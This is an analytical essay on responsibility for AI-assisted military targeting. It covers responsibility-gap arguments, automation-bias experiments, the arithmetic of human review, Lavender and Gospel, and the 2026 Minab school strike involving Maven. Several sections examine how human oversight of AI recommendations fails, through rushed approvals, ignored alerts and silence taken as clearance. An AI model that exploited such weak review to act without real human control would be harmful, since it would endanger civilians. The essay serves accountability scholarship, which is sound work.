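Customary law fills much of the gap because it binds every state to some form of distinction, proportionality, precautions and command responsibility, although states dispute the details. The United States is also a party to the Fourth Hague Convention of 1907, which makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces. The ICC can try nationals of a non-member for crimes committed on a member's territory, and any state can court-martial its own soldiers. Lawyers assessing the 2026 strike on the school in Minab must rely largely on customary law because neither the United States nor Iran has ratified either treaty.

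### The responsibility gap

Sometimes a civilian is killed, everyone involved was honest, and no court can convict anyone. Such cases existed long before computers, but two philosophers have argued that machines which learn or choose for themselves create a new kind of case.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from ordinary machines. A manual tells the operator what the machine will do, and by using it accordingly the operator accepts responsibility for the results. If a candle explodes, the manufacturer answers, because exploding is not something candles are supposed to do. Learning machines break this arrangement:

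1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. The makers and operators of a machine that goes on learning in use cannot, in principle, predict what it will do, so they lack that control.
3. Therefore there are actions of such machines for which nobody can fairly bear responsibility.

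Matthias discusses software that diagnoses lung cancer. A doctor could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but Matthias replies that the software is meant for places without a specialist. That reply seems not to apply to an army that has an officer to check the output of its decision support system. Matthias also holds that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them. Both may be true for a captain who has one symbol to go on and a few minutes to decide.

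Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it acts for reasons of its own. Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians.
2. The programmers cannot, if they disclosed the risk or if the machine has learned to make choices they could not foresee.
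3. The commander cannot, because orders influence the machine's choices but do not determine them.
4. The machine cannot, because punishing it would require that it could suffer.
5. Therefore it is unethical to use such weapons.

Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' control but too little to deserve punishment themselves.

He accepts that requiring human approval avoids the dilemma in the short to medium term, but adds that a version of it returns when people depend on information from an AI. His example is a fighter pilot whose display turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. The captain's map works in much the same way.

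Whether the argument covers her case depends on the third premise. Sparrow concedes that a merely unpredictable weapon resembles long-range artillery, where the officer who orders fire answers for shells that land off target. On his account, the officer stops being responsible only when the machine really chooses its targets. Software that mistakes a lorry for a launcher has not chosen anything in the sense Sparrow needs, so the captain's case is closer to the artillery case.

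### Replies to the argument

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* calls Sparrow's argument flawed and denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle. Other replies to Sparrow are based on how armies already work rather than on metaphysics.

Commanders have always answered for things they could not predict. Filler notes that human decisions under stress are also opaque, shaped by fear, memory and poor information, yet officers are still considered responsible for their troops. According to Bo, Heller argues that a responsibility gap matters only if it is larger than the one that exists when states use human soldiers alone. Bo replies that the existing gap does not justify complacency, and that the two can hardly be compared because armies lack statistics on human targeting errors.

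The comparison with troops and shells is only partly convincing. Unlike a soldier who disobeys, a program cannot take part of the blame. Gunners also have tables of how far shells scatter, while a classifier's error rate can change with a new region or a software update, and perhaps nobody has measured it since.

A better reply places responsibility on the decision to deploy an unpredictable system, which someone did control. Filler argues that people must not use a system in a setting where they cannot reliably understand it, and that whoever authorises its use there anyway is culpable. The ICRC similarly regards an autonomous weapon as indiscriminate by nature if its user cannot predict its effects. Even Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a machine without a proper warning of its dangers.

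But that moment may come months before the strike, in a procurement office. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* uses the term "temporal displacement" for this interval between authorising a system and its attack, which lets a commander disclaim knowledge of what the system specifically did. A court would also struggle to convict an official who approved faulty software, because the official never intended to attack a civilian.

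The right remedy also depends on what is missing after the driver's death. If nobody deserves punishment, compensation from the state is better than a weak prosecution. If the captain cannot explain why the truck looked like a launcher, she needed a better display and better training. If the public never learns what happened, the remedy is an inquiry that publishes its findings. If the engineers never thought that civilian trucks were their concern, somebody should have made them responsible for considering them before the system went into use. No single reform would meet all of these needs, and a conviction would meet at most one.

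### Many hands, and the last pair

Nicholas Carroll's essay *Moral Machines on the Battlefield* (2026), published on The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence website, describes a targeting system that mistakes a building for a military installation. The operator, under time pressure, trusted the system's high confidence level, the developers may have trained it on flawed data, and the commander approved its deployment. Carroll asks which of them, if any, was at fault.

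The same thing happens without AI. Bo quotes the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on ordinary air strikes. The specialist who estimates casualties can feel that the commander forced them to make an unrealistic estimate. The commander can believe that the strike was within the limits and the information was good. Everyone can then blame the intelligence. The many hands problem protects everyone involved because each person's contribution looks too small or too innocent to make them responsible for the result.

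Bo thinks AI makes it harder to assign responsibility, for reasons beyond the number of people involved. Engineers' assumptions shape what the software flags, which in turn shapes what officers look for. Some human mistakes are "forced errors", in which a person makes the final mistake but earlier parts of the system made it inevitable. An investigator who looks only for that person will misidentify the cause.

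When many people contribute to a decision, the blame for a failure can fall on nobody or entirely on one person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines the second outcome. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the system's reputation.

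Elish's main case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as planned, but a relief valve jammed open and water drained from the core. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the core, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps.

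Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Yet the plant's managers had known for weeks that the pipe kept clogging and had not shut the reactor down. Elish argues that the operators made wrong decisions because they had wrong information, and that the designers, managers and regulators behind that information attracted much less attention.

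The captain was the last person to decide, her name is in the radio log, and the symbol on her map looked certain. Features meant to help her could also be used against her. If the system recorded that she had opened a heatmap and pressed "confirm", her decision would look informed, even if she had not had time to understand the image.

### Naming one accountable person

Armed forces can try to settle the question in advance by naming one person who answers for a system, as some national rules now require. *Meaningful human command* (2023) gives a legal reason for this, which is that every military unit, whether of people or machines, must be under the command of a member of the armed forces. A specific person must therefore direct an autonomous system and account for its behaviour. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, go further and propose "blank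 check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous devices do.

This would solve part of the problem. The driver's family, a parliament or an investigator would know whom to question, and a general who had signed could explain the decision, pay compensation and resign. But a criminal court could not convict the general on the signature alone, because it does not show that the general intended to kill the driver or ignored a known risk. Sparrow's objection also remains, since it is unfair to punish officers for events they could not control, even if they agreed to the punishment beforehand.

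Naming someone therefore works for the duties to explain and to put things right, but much less well for blame. Even for those duties, the person named becomes a scapegoat if they lack the matching powers, such as seeing the test results, refusing the system and slowing the operation down. The captain had none of these powers and could only decide not to fire. The officer who approved the software for the captain's brigade may have had all three, and should have to answer alongside her.

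Filler divides responsibility according to authority. Developers answer for foreseeable limitations and biases in the design, operators for their judgement in context, commanders for authorising use, and states for the legal and institutional framework. This is fairer than holding one person responsible, but it could bring back the problem of many hands, because each of the four can blame the others. An inquiry would have to question all of them, including those far from the bridge.

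### Is the worry misplaced?

Filler, writing for a US defence institute, considers much of the ethical anxiety about military AI misplaced. He attributes any gap in accountability to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" rather than to the technology, and above all to leaders who use a machine's output to shield themselves from moral responsibility. He sees AI as the latest in a long history of weapons that put distance between those who use force and those who suffer it, and he thinks its logs could make decisions easier to examine than human memory does. He therefore argues that an officer who cannot explain under what conditions a system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it.

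A 2026 essay in The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, describes an officer who could not meet that standard. At 2.47 am the officer receives a target recommendation with a confidence of 0.94. It comes from an ally's model and draws on sixteen hours of work by the ally's analysts, whom the officer has never met. The officer has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, including thirty for the legal adviser. No published Australian doctrine settles how the rules on attacks apply to such a recommendation, so the officer improvises and asks the adviser whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own. The strike goes well, and the officer thinks about it for six months. The essay argues that Australian commanders already have to answer for recommendations they did not build or review and cannot fully audit.

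The scene is an illustration, not a documented strike, but it shows a difficulty in Filler's position. By his standard the officer should refuse, and the essay ends with a reminder that readers can say no. Refusing at 2.47 would stop only that strike. People with more time and information had already decided to send the officer into that room with an ally's model and no agreed procedure. If Filler is right that the gap is an institutional choice, those people should answer for it first. Criminal law is poorly suited to reaching them, so the remaining options are to discipline senior officers and hold the state responsible.

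## Does a human who approves a recommendation exercise judgement?

An approval involves judgement only if the person could have reached a different answer for good reasons. The officer at 2.47 am had ninety seconds, a confidence score and the power to say yes or no. Armed forces cite approvals like that officer's as proof that humans remain in control.

To exercise judgement, a person needs time to form a view and some information that did not come from the system, because looking again at the same symbol cannot reveal that it is wrong. They also need to be able to question the output, for example by asking how old a database entry is or what else the object might be. Finally, they need a real option to refuse, without superiors treating every refusal as a failure to keep up. The captain at the bridge had a few minutes, a drone film and the power to refuse, but her map gave her no way to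 question the label.

An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) argues against placing so much emphasis on the final approval. In its example, a commander has already set the area, the kinds of target, the confidence threshold and the procedure for aborting. An operator who has been awake for 18 hours then has seconds to confirm the result, and the approval may be only a formality. This is true of many final approvals, and a commander who sets such limits does exercise judgement. But somebody still has to check whether a particular truck is a kind of vehicle the limits allow the force to attack, or accept in advance that the system will misidentify some trucks.

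### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's output when it is right. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

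Lawyers and ethicists often assume that officers will defer to targeting software. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers this plausible but calls for rigorous empirical research on how such systems affect decisions in war. So far, the evidence comes from only a few experiments.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports a large early experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training, and varied at random whether the advice was right. A control group received no advice.

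People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, while those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to over-trust it. That tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the study provides little evidence about experts.

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of lay people by citing research in which experts and the public made decisions of similar quality. For the 2026 study, Kahn and her co-authors tested that assumption by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten aircraft. The figures for AI advice come from the five easier rounds, in which participants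 could verify the answer themselves.

| | West Point cadets | Public of similar age and education |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Easy rounds with AI advice in which people switched to a wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following a wrong AI recommendation | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the most useful because it covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and knowledge of it. The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to be misled, so lay people are a poor substitute for people with military training. The adjustment for practice scores matters because 52% is barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to defer to the AI.

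Kahn and colleagues also found that cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, but that using an AI rather than a human adviser made no significant difference. They take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the researchers had randomised the accuracy of the advice, so the label was no guide to whether a given recommendation was right. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, which in an army is sensible only if the claim is true and the system was tested in conditions like those where it is now used.

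The study's figure for algorithm aversion, about 45% in both groups, needs more caution. Kahn and colleagues counted people as averse if the AI was right and they did not switch to its answer. According to the paper, they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the total of 516 rounds for the cadets is about the number of all easy rounds with AI advice. The figure therefore seems to include cadets who were right from the start and had no reason to switch, so it doesn't show that cadets reject nearly half of the good advice they get.

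The automation bias figure also leaves out participants who were already wrong, received wrong advice and stayed wrong, because the study did not count them as misled. Every participant answered before seeing any advice, whereas the captain saw "probable launcher" first and looked at the film, if at all, with that label in mind.

This task differs from work in an operations room in larger ways. The cadets were about 22 years old and had volunteered for a tiny amount of course credit. They had not been kept awake, nobody was waiting for their answer, and no civilians could die. The comparison with the public sample cannot show that training caused the difference, because the cadets had also chosen a military career, knew more about AI, and were surveyed three years later. The researchers acknowledge this and call for experiments with serving officers. The 8.3% is good evidence that deference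 varies with who is deciding, but it is not an estimate of how often a targeting officer would approve a wrong strike.

Experienced professionals can perform much worse when the AI system they are using deteriorates. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a November 2026 experiment in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI. As the researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 0%, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of the physicians mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

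One group of physicians had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer, a common proposal for reducing automation bias. In the final block this group scored 52%, lower than the 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Over a third of the participants were still in training, and AI systems rarely fail so abruptly in practice, so the result does not rule out the technique, but an army should test it before relying on it. The West Point experiment cannot show whether the technique helps, because every cadet answered before seeing the AI's answer.

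### The arithmetic of review

American and Israeli forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, according to *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* from CIGI, a Canadian think tank. That is one target every 86 seconds on average. If 20 teams had worked in parallel without a break, each would have had about 29 minutes per target.

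These figures limit how much review could have taken place that day. A single commander who approved every strike could have spent an average of at most 86 seconds on each. The figures do not measure earlier review, and staffs prepare many targets weeks or years in advance. A building struck in the first hour may have gone through a full validation board the previous autumn. But a site can change between the board's meeting and the strike, as the school in Minab shows.

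The number of people involved matters as much as the time they have. According to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people at the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. If each team worked around the clock on 1,000 targets a day, the larger one could spend 48 hours of labour on each target and the smaller one 29 minutes. Much of the labour that Maven saves is presumably clerical, such as copying coordinates between systems, but Maven may also have removed useful disagreement between analysts reading the same report.

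A simple formula shows what review can achieve:

errors left after review = N × e × (1 − d)

If a share e of N recommendations is wrong and reviewers detect a share d of the wrong ones, they miss N × e × (1 − d) errors. In an illustrative case where 10% of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, reviewers who catch half of the errors miss 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 50, while reviewers who catch 90% miss 10.

The three quantities affect one another. Faster software raises N and leaves less time for each case, which probably lowers d. More accurate software lowers e but can also lower d. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors when a system's accuracy was constant than when it varied. Suppose engineers cut the error rate from 10% to 5%, but reviewers, now used to the software being right, catch only 20% of the errors instead of 60%. Reviewers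 would miss 40 errors, the same number as before.

Adding a second reviewer helps only if that person can see something the first could not. If two reviewers each catch half of the errors independently, 25 of the original 100 errors remain. If both look at the same outdated map, they are likely to miss the same errors, so the second signature makes the record look better but may not reduce the number of errors.

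The formula counts wrong recommendations, not deaths or unlawful strikes, and it leaves out correct recommendations that reviewers reject. Its main use is to show that an army would need to know d to claim that human review works, but as Bo pointed out, armies lack statistics on human targeting errors.

### Lavender and Gospel

The most detailed allegations about a real review process concern Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people in a database for possible attack. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was a man. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, also said the army knew from a sample that about 10% of the people marked had been marked in error and had only a loose connection to militant groups or none. *Civilian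 Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) discusses the allegation that operators treated Lavender's outputs like human decisions.

If the account is accurate, the check was too narrow as well as too short. Confirming that the target is a man would expose a wrongly marked woman, but not a wrongly marked policeman or a man who shares a militant's name. If the check caught an assumed 5% of the errors, 95 of the 100 wrong names in every 1,000 would remain, even if reviewers spent ten minutes on each name.

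The Israeli military disputed the report, describing Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the army's own rules.

Kahn and colleagues also doubt the 20-second figure. Citing later reporting in the *Washington Post*, they write that accounts of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted. Even if they are right, the allegation is not necessarily less serious. An inquiry should start in the operations room if officers skipped checks that their orders required, but with the commanders if they knew roughly how often the system was wrong and approved that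 level of confidence, because they then made the decisive judgement. Both accounts could also be true, since a commander can accept a low confidence threshold and leave little time for review.

Less is public about how carefully analysts examined the buildings that Gospel proposed. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the army's target-producing software had generated 100 targets a day in Gaza during the fighting of May 2021, compared with 50 a year previously. That is about 730 times the earlier rate. The number of qualified reviewers cannot have grown nearly as much, so either each target received far less human attention or the software had taken over work that people used to do. Kochavi, who had run out of targets in the past, understandably presented the increase as an achievement, but it is also a reason to ask for the error rate.

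### Dorsey's objection to counting

Even if the system identifies every target correctly, reviewers must still decide whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and they can fail at this. Dorsey (2025) argues in *Proportionality under Pressure* that software risks turning this decision into a calculation.

Dorsey, a legal scholar, starts with a practice older than the current software. Several armed forces have used a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value". If the expected number of civilian deaths is below this value, a strike may go ahead without approval from a higher level. Dorsey quotes one of Abraham's sources, who said that anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two could be bombed with 20 civilian deaths as collateral damage "even without special permission".

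A fixed number cannot reflect the military advantage of a particular attack, on which proportionality depends. Suppose the cutoff is 10 civilian deaths. A strike that would probably kill four civilians to hit a lone lookout falls below it, although those deaths may well be excessive. A strike that would probably kill twelve to hit a headquarters goes to a higher level, although it might be lawful. Planners may have considered the typical military advantage when they chose the number, but they could not have known that of these two strikes.

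Dorsey thinks AI makes this worse. A casualty estimate from a model looks like an optimised solution, which discourages people from questioning it. The estimate can also anchor later judgements. If software first predicts three deaths and a drone then shows a crowded bus stop, a commander may revise the estimate to five when a fresh count would have given fifteen. Commanders who keep following recommendations may also lose the skill to assess proportionality without them. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (2026), a later article by Dorsey, traces the reliance on numbers to the Vietnam War. It adds that attackers must exhaust the precautions that protect civilians, both before and while they weigh harm against advantage. An officer who begins with the casualty estimate may never ask whether attacking at a different hour or with a smaller bomb would have spared all the civilians.

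The objection is right about the law but less convincing as a case against numbers. A cutoff determines who must approve a strike, and it becomes a legal error only when staff treat "below the cutoff" as "proportionate". Superiors can lower it, even to zero, and an investigator can read it afterwards. An officer who relies on intuition may apply a cutoff too, but nobody else can see it. Dorsey's claims about anchoring and lost skills are also predictions, which she supports with research from other fields rather than observations of commanders.

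No human decision-maker is completely rational, free of bias and in control of the technology, but lawyers tend to imagine one who is, as Anna Rosalie Greipl points out in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025). In her example, software may flag a civilian with a disability as a threat because of the way they walk. An officer who shares the assumption behind the software is likely to miss the mistake, and more time would not help, because the officer would be checking the machine against the same prejudice.

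Dorsey and Greipl both accept that AI can also help to protect civilians. Software could warn that a database entry is nine years old, that new images no longer match the description of a building, or that people have entered it since the last casualty estimate. Such warnings would raise d, provided they draw on data that the original recommendation did not use. Automation bias is also less dangerous with warnings, because an officer who trusts a false one risks losing a target rather than killing a family. The danger is that officers who get used to warnings may treat the absence of one as clearance. The West Point experiment could not measure such errors of omission.

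Whether civilians benefit overall depends on how an army uses the effort that software saves. Suppose that staff working by hand misidentify 15% of targets and software misidentifies 10%. If the army keeps to 100 targets, software reduces its mistakes from 15 to 10. If the army uses the software to reach 1,000 targets, it makes 100 mistakes. Defenders of AI targeting can then truthfully cite the lower error rate, while critics cite the higher total.

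### What could make review more than a formality

At a hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Military Times). The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, and none represented the Pentagon (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, hearing notice). The experiments support the warning that approval can fail, but they do not show how often it fails in war.

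Training is the least controversial remedy. In remarks published by CSET, the speaker rejects the idea that a human in the loop is automatically a failsafe, and describes the result as accountability "in the thin sense", because everyone knows whom to blame but nobody has made sure that the person was prepared. The speaker calls for certification, regular exercises and engineers embedded in military units. Exercises could also supply the missing value of d. If instructors plant 20 false targets among the real ones and a staff catches 14, its d is about 70%. With so few cases, the true value could lie between about 46% and 88%, so between 12 and 54 of the 100 errors in the illustration would remain. An army would need many such exercises, in conditions as tiring as the real ones, to know how good its reviewers are.

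Requiring a second check addresses the approver's lack of independent information. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported that three members of the House introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. This is better than requiring a second signature because it requires different evidence. But an analyst's note may describe the same drone footage that the software analysed, so the rule would work better if it required evidence with a different origin.

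ARI, an American advocacy group, wants to slow the process down by requiring at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack. That delay might stop someone from pressing a button by reflex. But five seconds is less than the 7 to 10 seconds cadets had to tell one aircraft from another, and nobody could assess proportionality in that time. Greipl expects time limits to reduce the risk somewhat but not to be enough.

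Giving the extra time to the targets where a strike is most likely to endanger civilians would be more useful. Twenty people working around the clock have 480 hours of labour in a day. If they spend 15 minutes on each of 900 low-risk targets, they use 225 hours and have about two and a half hours left for each of 100 high-risk ones. This requires no extra staff or reduction in strikes, but someone has to sort the targets correctly beforehand, probably using the same database. A building whose civilian use is missing from the records would then be classed as low-risk and get only 15 minutes.

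## What does the strike on the Minab school show?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. American records still listed the building as part of the naval base next door, although it had become a school about ten years earlier. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the public account of the American side comes mostly from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists.

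### How a school stayed on a target list

The school building once belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, dates its separation from the base to between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. Someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The rest of the block stayed military, and Human Rights Watch (2026) places the school on the inner border of the compound. The planners correctly treated the base as a lawful target, but they were wrong about the school at its edge.

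An American intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached a commander. The official records centre on the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, criticised long-standing deficiencies. When Bloomberg asked the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs both databases, about the flaws, a spokesperson referred only to the thorough work of its analysts.

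Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The New York Times reported that they used seven-year-old images, which would date from about 2019. By then, the fence and the sports field had been there for at least three years. If both reports are right, the images should already have shown a school, so their age cannot fully explain the mistake. The reviewers may have looked at them with the label "naval base" in mind, or checked only whether the building was still standing.

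The Defense Intelligence Agency had historically given Iran's navy a lower priority than Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

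Officers at Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly took the DIA's entry and created coordinates for the strike without checking whether the entry was current. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) describes the usual procedure, drawing on interviews with former military leaders. The compound would have been a deliberate target, on a list that CENTCOM had built up over decades and that military lawyers could examine. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had seen anything odd, they would have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for this comparison at Minab.

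It is also unclear whether target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence, took place. American doctrine makes this step optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. CENTCOM did review its targets before operations against Iran, but reviewing a list can be much less thorough than vetting each target on it.

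Three of CNN's sources make a more serious allegation. They say staff ignored repeated alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform to re-verify outdated intelligence, for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If this is true, the staff had a reason to doubt the entry and chose speed. The staff behind the Minab strike had years to check a fixed building, far longer than the minutes the captain at the bridge had to decide about a moving truck.

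### The strike and the dead

The school was in session when the war began that morning. Teachers told the children to go home and phoned their parents, but many parents said the missiles arrived within about half an hour. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian casualties, collected testimony from survivors. A teacher who was in the yard said the first missile hit at about 11.16 am and the second less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor described a longer gap, in which staff moved pupils to the prayer room and called their parents before the second missile struck that room. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran also counted two hits, but Iran's education ministry said there were three.

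The interval between the first and second missiles limited how much control anyone had after the first exploded. If it was under a minute, the second missile was already on its way, and nobody could have reconsidered. If it was long enough for several phone calls, investigators need to ask whether anyone was watching and could still have stopped the second missile.

The death tolls also differ. On 11 March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) and OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave different minimum figures, and Iranian officials later lowered their own.

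| Who gave the figure | When | People killed |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | First days | 168 |
| OPB | 11 March | At least 165 |
| The Intercept | 11 March | At least 175 |
| Prosecutor of Minab County | 9 April | 156, including 120 pupils and an unborn child |
| Airwars | October | At least 157, including 123 children |

Some outlets cite Iranian state media for a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults. This is probably a misunderstanding, since the prosecutor said the earlier figure of 168 covered all the dead. The Airwars count is the most reliable because its researchers identified each of the 157 by name. They relied on public reports, including Iranian ones, because independent investigators could not work freely in Minab.

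### An inquiry without a published result

Weapons experts identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which only the United States was known to use in this war. ProPublica reports that President Trump told reporters on 7 March, without evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, standing beside him, said only that the matter was under investigation. A day later the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk hitting the site next to the school.

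Anonymous officials said that by 11 March a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation that was to include everyone from the planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. The investigators submitted their findings to CENTCOM in April. An official quoted in a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent attributed the later delay to the need to look further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers. Yet a US official told AP (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit.

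In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its inquiry into the strike, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. That month, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that a related review of the intelligence had been delayed. The inquiry was still unpublished on 22 September, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting.

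The government has confirmed much less than was leaked. Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, conceded on 19 May that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The government has not formally accepted responsibility or confirmed the outdated entry, the 2019 note or the ignored alerts.

### What Maven did

The Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar data, reports from human sources and other feeds in one program. Officers can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging, and work that once took hours or days now takes minutes. The system can suggest targets, help rank them and recommend munitions. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude search and summarise documents for it. The Pentagon insists that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own and that human commanders decide on every strike.

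Reports differ on how much of the target list came from AI. The Decoder writes that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. These roles are hard to separate in practice, because an officer who receives a thousand points of interest in a day will probably start with those at the top of the list.

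In March, officials thought it unlikely that AI had caused the mistake. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists. They said Maven's AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site the military had known about for years. Albergotti concludes that AI probably would not have made this error, because an internet search or a closer look at the images could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

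That argument concerns software that searches the internet and compares images, and it has little bearing on software that takes its labels from an official database. In September, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, and that some staff had expected the system to warn them if intelligence was out of date. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data.

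The March and September accounts are compatible. People left the wrong label in the database, and software may then have passed it on. Just Security had warned that a system like Maven could have given an old classification a false air of analytical confidence. Even if Maven's part was small, the staff's expectation is troubling because they may have taken the absence of a warning as clearance.

Bloomberg's report is harder to reconcile with CNN's. If staff were waiting for a warning from Maven that never came, the designers and whoever trained the staff need to explain why. If the alerts appeared and staff dismissed them, the explanation needs to come from those staff and the superiors who set the pace. Both could have happened, for example if the alerts appeared in a different program from the one the approvers used. Establishing what happened would require the system logs.

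Palantir is right that the DIA owns the entry, but a supplier controls whether a recommendation shows the date of the evidence behind it, at least if the customer allows it.

### What the Pentagon changed before and after

Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidents like this one. ProPublica reported that the Pentagon then cut the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm. Early in the war, the Wall Street Journal warned that human review of lethal decisions was underfunded. No public evidence shows that the cuts caused this strike, and the database was wrong long before them. But the cuts made it less likely that anyone would look for civilians near the target, and staff with that job would have been well placed to find a school with a painted sports field.

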